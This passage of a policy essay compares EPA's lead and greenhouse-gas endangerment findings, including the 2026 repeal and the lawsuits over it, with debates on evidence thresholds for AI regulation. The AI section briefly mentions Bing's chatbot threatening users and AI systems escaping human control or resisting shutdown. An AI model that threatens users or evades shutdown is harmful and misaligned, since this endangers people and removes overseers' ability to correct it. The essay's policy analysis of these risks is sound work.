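EPA applied the same wording to lead again in October 2023, when it found that exhaust from piston-engine aircraft contributes to lead pollution that endangers health. The finding obliges the government to write standards, but it does not limit the lead in aviation fuel. A 2024 statute requires airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep offering it until the end of 2030, unless they can supply an approved unleaded fuel sooner. The obstacle now is the lack of a replacement fuel that suits the whole fleet,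 not doubt that lead is harmful.

### The repeal of 2026

On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed the 2009 finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The proposal had also challenged the science, but EPA dropped that argument. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the final rule as one that "does not turn on scientific findings" about climate change. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, a critical analysis from Harvard, set out EPA's main arguments about the vehicle clause:

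- It covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure.
- Emissions from new American vehicles must endanger health or welfare by themselves, and their effect on the climate is too small.
- EPA must consider the cost and effectiveness of standards before it makes a finding, and standards for vehicles would be costly and futile.

Most of this concerns the law's scope. A court could limit the law to local pollution and still hold, as in Ethyl, that "endanger" does not require proof of harm. But the summary of EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 7686) lists "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" among the terms the agency has reinterpreted. EPA also calls the causal links in climate change "too uncertain, conjectural, remote", which comes close to demanding the chain of proof that the court in Ethyl did not require.

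The requirement that a source be dangerous by itself is even harder to reconcile with the lead case. In 1973, EPA regulated exhaust as one contributor to people's total lead exposure, which also came from food and paint. Under the 2026 test, the industry's argument that people got more lead from food would have been much stronger.

EPA also cites the end of Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished it in 2024, in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, and judges now interpret statutes for themselves. This does little to weaken Ethyl, which was decided eight years before Chevron and which Congress endorsed in 1977. Courts also still defer to agencies on facts, including scientific ones. The change also doesn't help EPA defend the repeal, because its new, narrower reading gets no deference either. The Supreme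 Court refused to defer to a similar reading in 2007, when Chevron was still in force.

EPA has a better argument in the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The courts could use the doctrine to deny EPA authority over greenhouse gases without changing the meaning of "endanger."

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, and a coalition of states and local governments brought a parallel challenge, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that an order of 22 April set deadlines only for preliminary motions. In late July many of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, complaining that EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility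 argument between the proposal and the final rule. By mid-August the court had still set no timetable for the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

### Artificial intelligence

Both sides of the general debate about precaution cite leaded gasoline. Percival builds his case for precaution on it. John Graham, a White House regulatory official who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn, also listed lead among the harms that earlier action might have reduced. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have the same debate about how much evidence to require before acting, but they tend to use other examples.

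Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and others give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. The companies that would be regulated also pay for much of the research. Casper and his coauthors therefore recommend starting with rules that bring information into the open, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

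The paper's historical examples of industry delay are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The history of lead supports the same recommendation, because the government never did the follow-up research that its experts requested in 1926. The paper is less convincing when it puts quotations from critics of AI regulation next to ones from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates, because the critics of AI regulation may have better reasons for saying the same things.

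Those critics have a serious case. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Seventeen researchers, some with ties to AI companies, proposed requiring strong evidence for policies that are hard to undo. Their proposal is compatible with Ethyl, where EPA had substantial evidence and phased its limits in over several years.

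Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life, while accepting that experts disagree about the size of the risk. Ethyl does not support their claim about international law, because the court upheld an agency's choice under a domestic statute. Their argument depends on precaution being a binding principle of international law, and they acknowledge that its exact legal contours are still disputed.

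Legislatures have meanwhile set their own thresholds. California adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

| | Clean Air Act (1970) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Emissions that "will endanger" public health or welfare | Foreseeable and material risk of contributing to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Actual or reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society |
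| What the law covers | Any fuel or additive that EPA finds dangerous | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Consequence | EPA may limit or ban it | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Developers assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |

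"Foreseeable" is close to the 1977 wording, but EPA had to find that lead was dangerous before it could limit it. The AI laws normally cover any model with a large enough training run, and its developer must then look for the danger. These duties are closer to the research that the experts wanted in 1926 than to the lead limits of 1973.

A stricter AI rule modelled on the lead limits would lack several things that EPA had. Everyone agreed in 1973 that lead was a poison, and the dispute was about how much of it came from exhaust. With AI, the route to harm is fairly clear when someone uses a model to attack computers or build a weapon, but there is no such agreement about systems that escape human control. Doctors could also measure lead in blood. The number of computing operations used to train a model is at best comparable to grams of lead per gallon, since both measure what goes in. Casper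 and colleagues cite research showing that many AI safety tests mostly track a model's general ability, so AI has no good equivalent of the blood test.

Refiners could make octane in other ways for a small extra cost, but an AI developer that holds back a model's abilities may lose the benefits people wanted from it. Safeguards can sometimes remove a danger and leave most of the product intact. EPA also had a statute that named fuel additives, whereas a federal agency that tried to regulate advanced AI under an older, general law would have to overcome both Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine. Advocates of early action on AI therefore probably have to persuade legislators before they can make their case in court.

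The converter rule is a more promising model for AI, because EPA could adopt it without settling the medical dispute. Similarly, governments already regulate AI for ordinary reasons such as consumer safety and cybersecurity, and some of those rules could also reduce the larger risks. The EU AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to shut certain systems down safely, though Druzin and colleagues doubt this would work against a system that had escaped control.

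The strongest reason to act earlier on AI than EPA did on lead is that harm from AI may be harder to reverse. Blood lead began to fall within a few years of the first cuts, though harm to children's brains could be permanent. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and nobody could correct a policy after a catastrophe on the scale that Druzin and colleagues fear. Ethyl partly supports this argument, since the court allowed a smaller chance of a greater harm to count as danger. But EPA still had to show from evidence that the chance was real.
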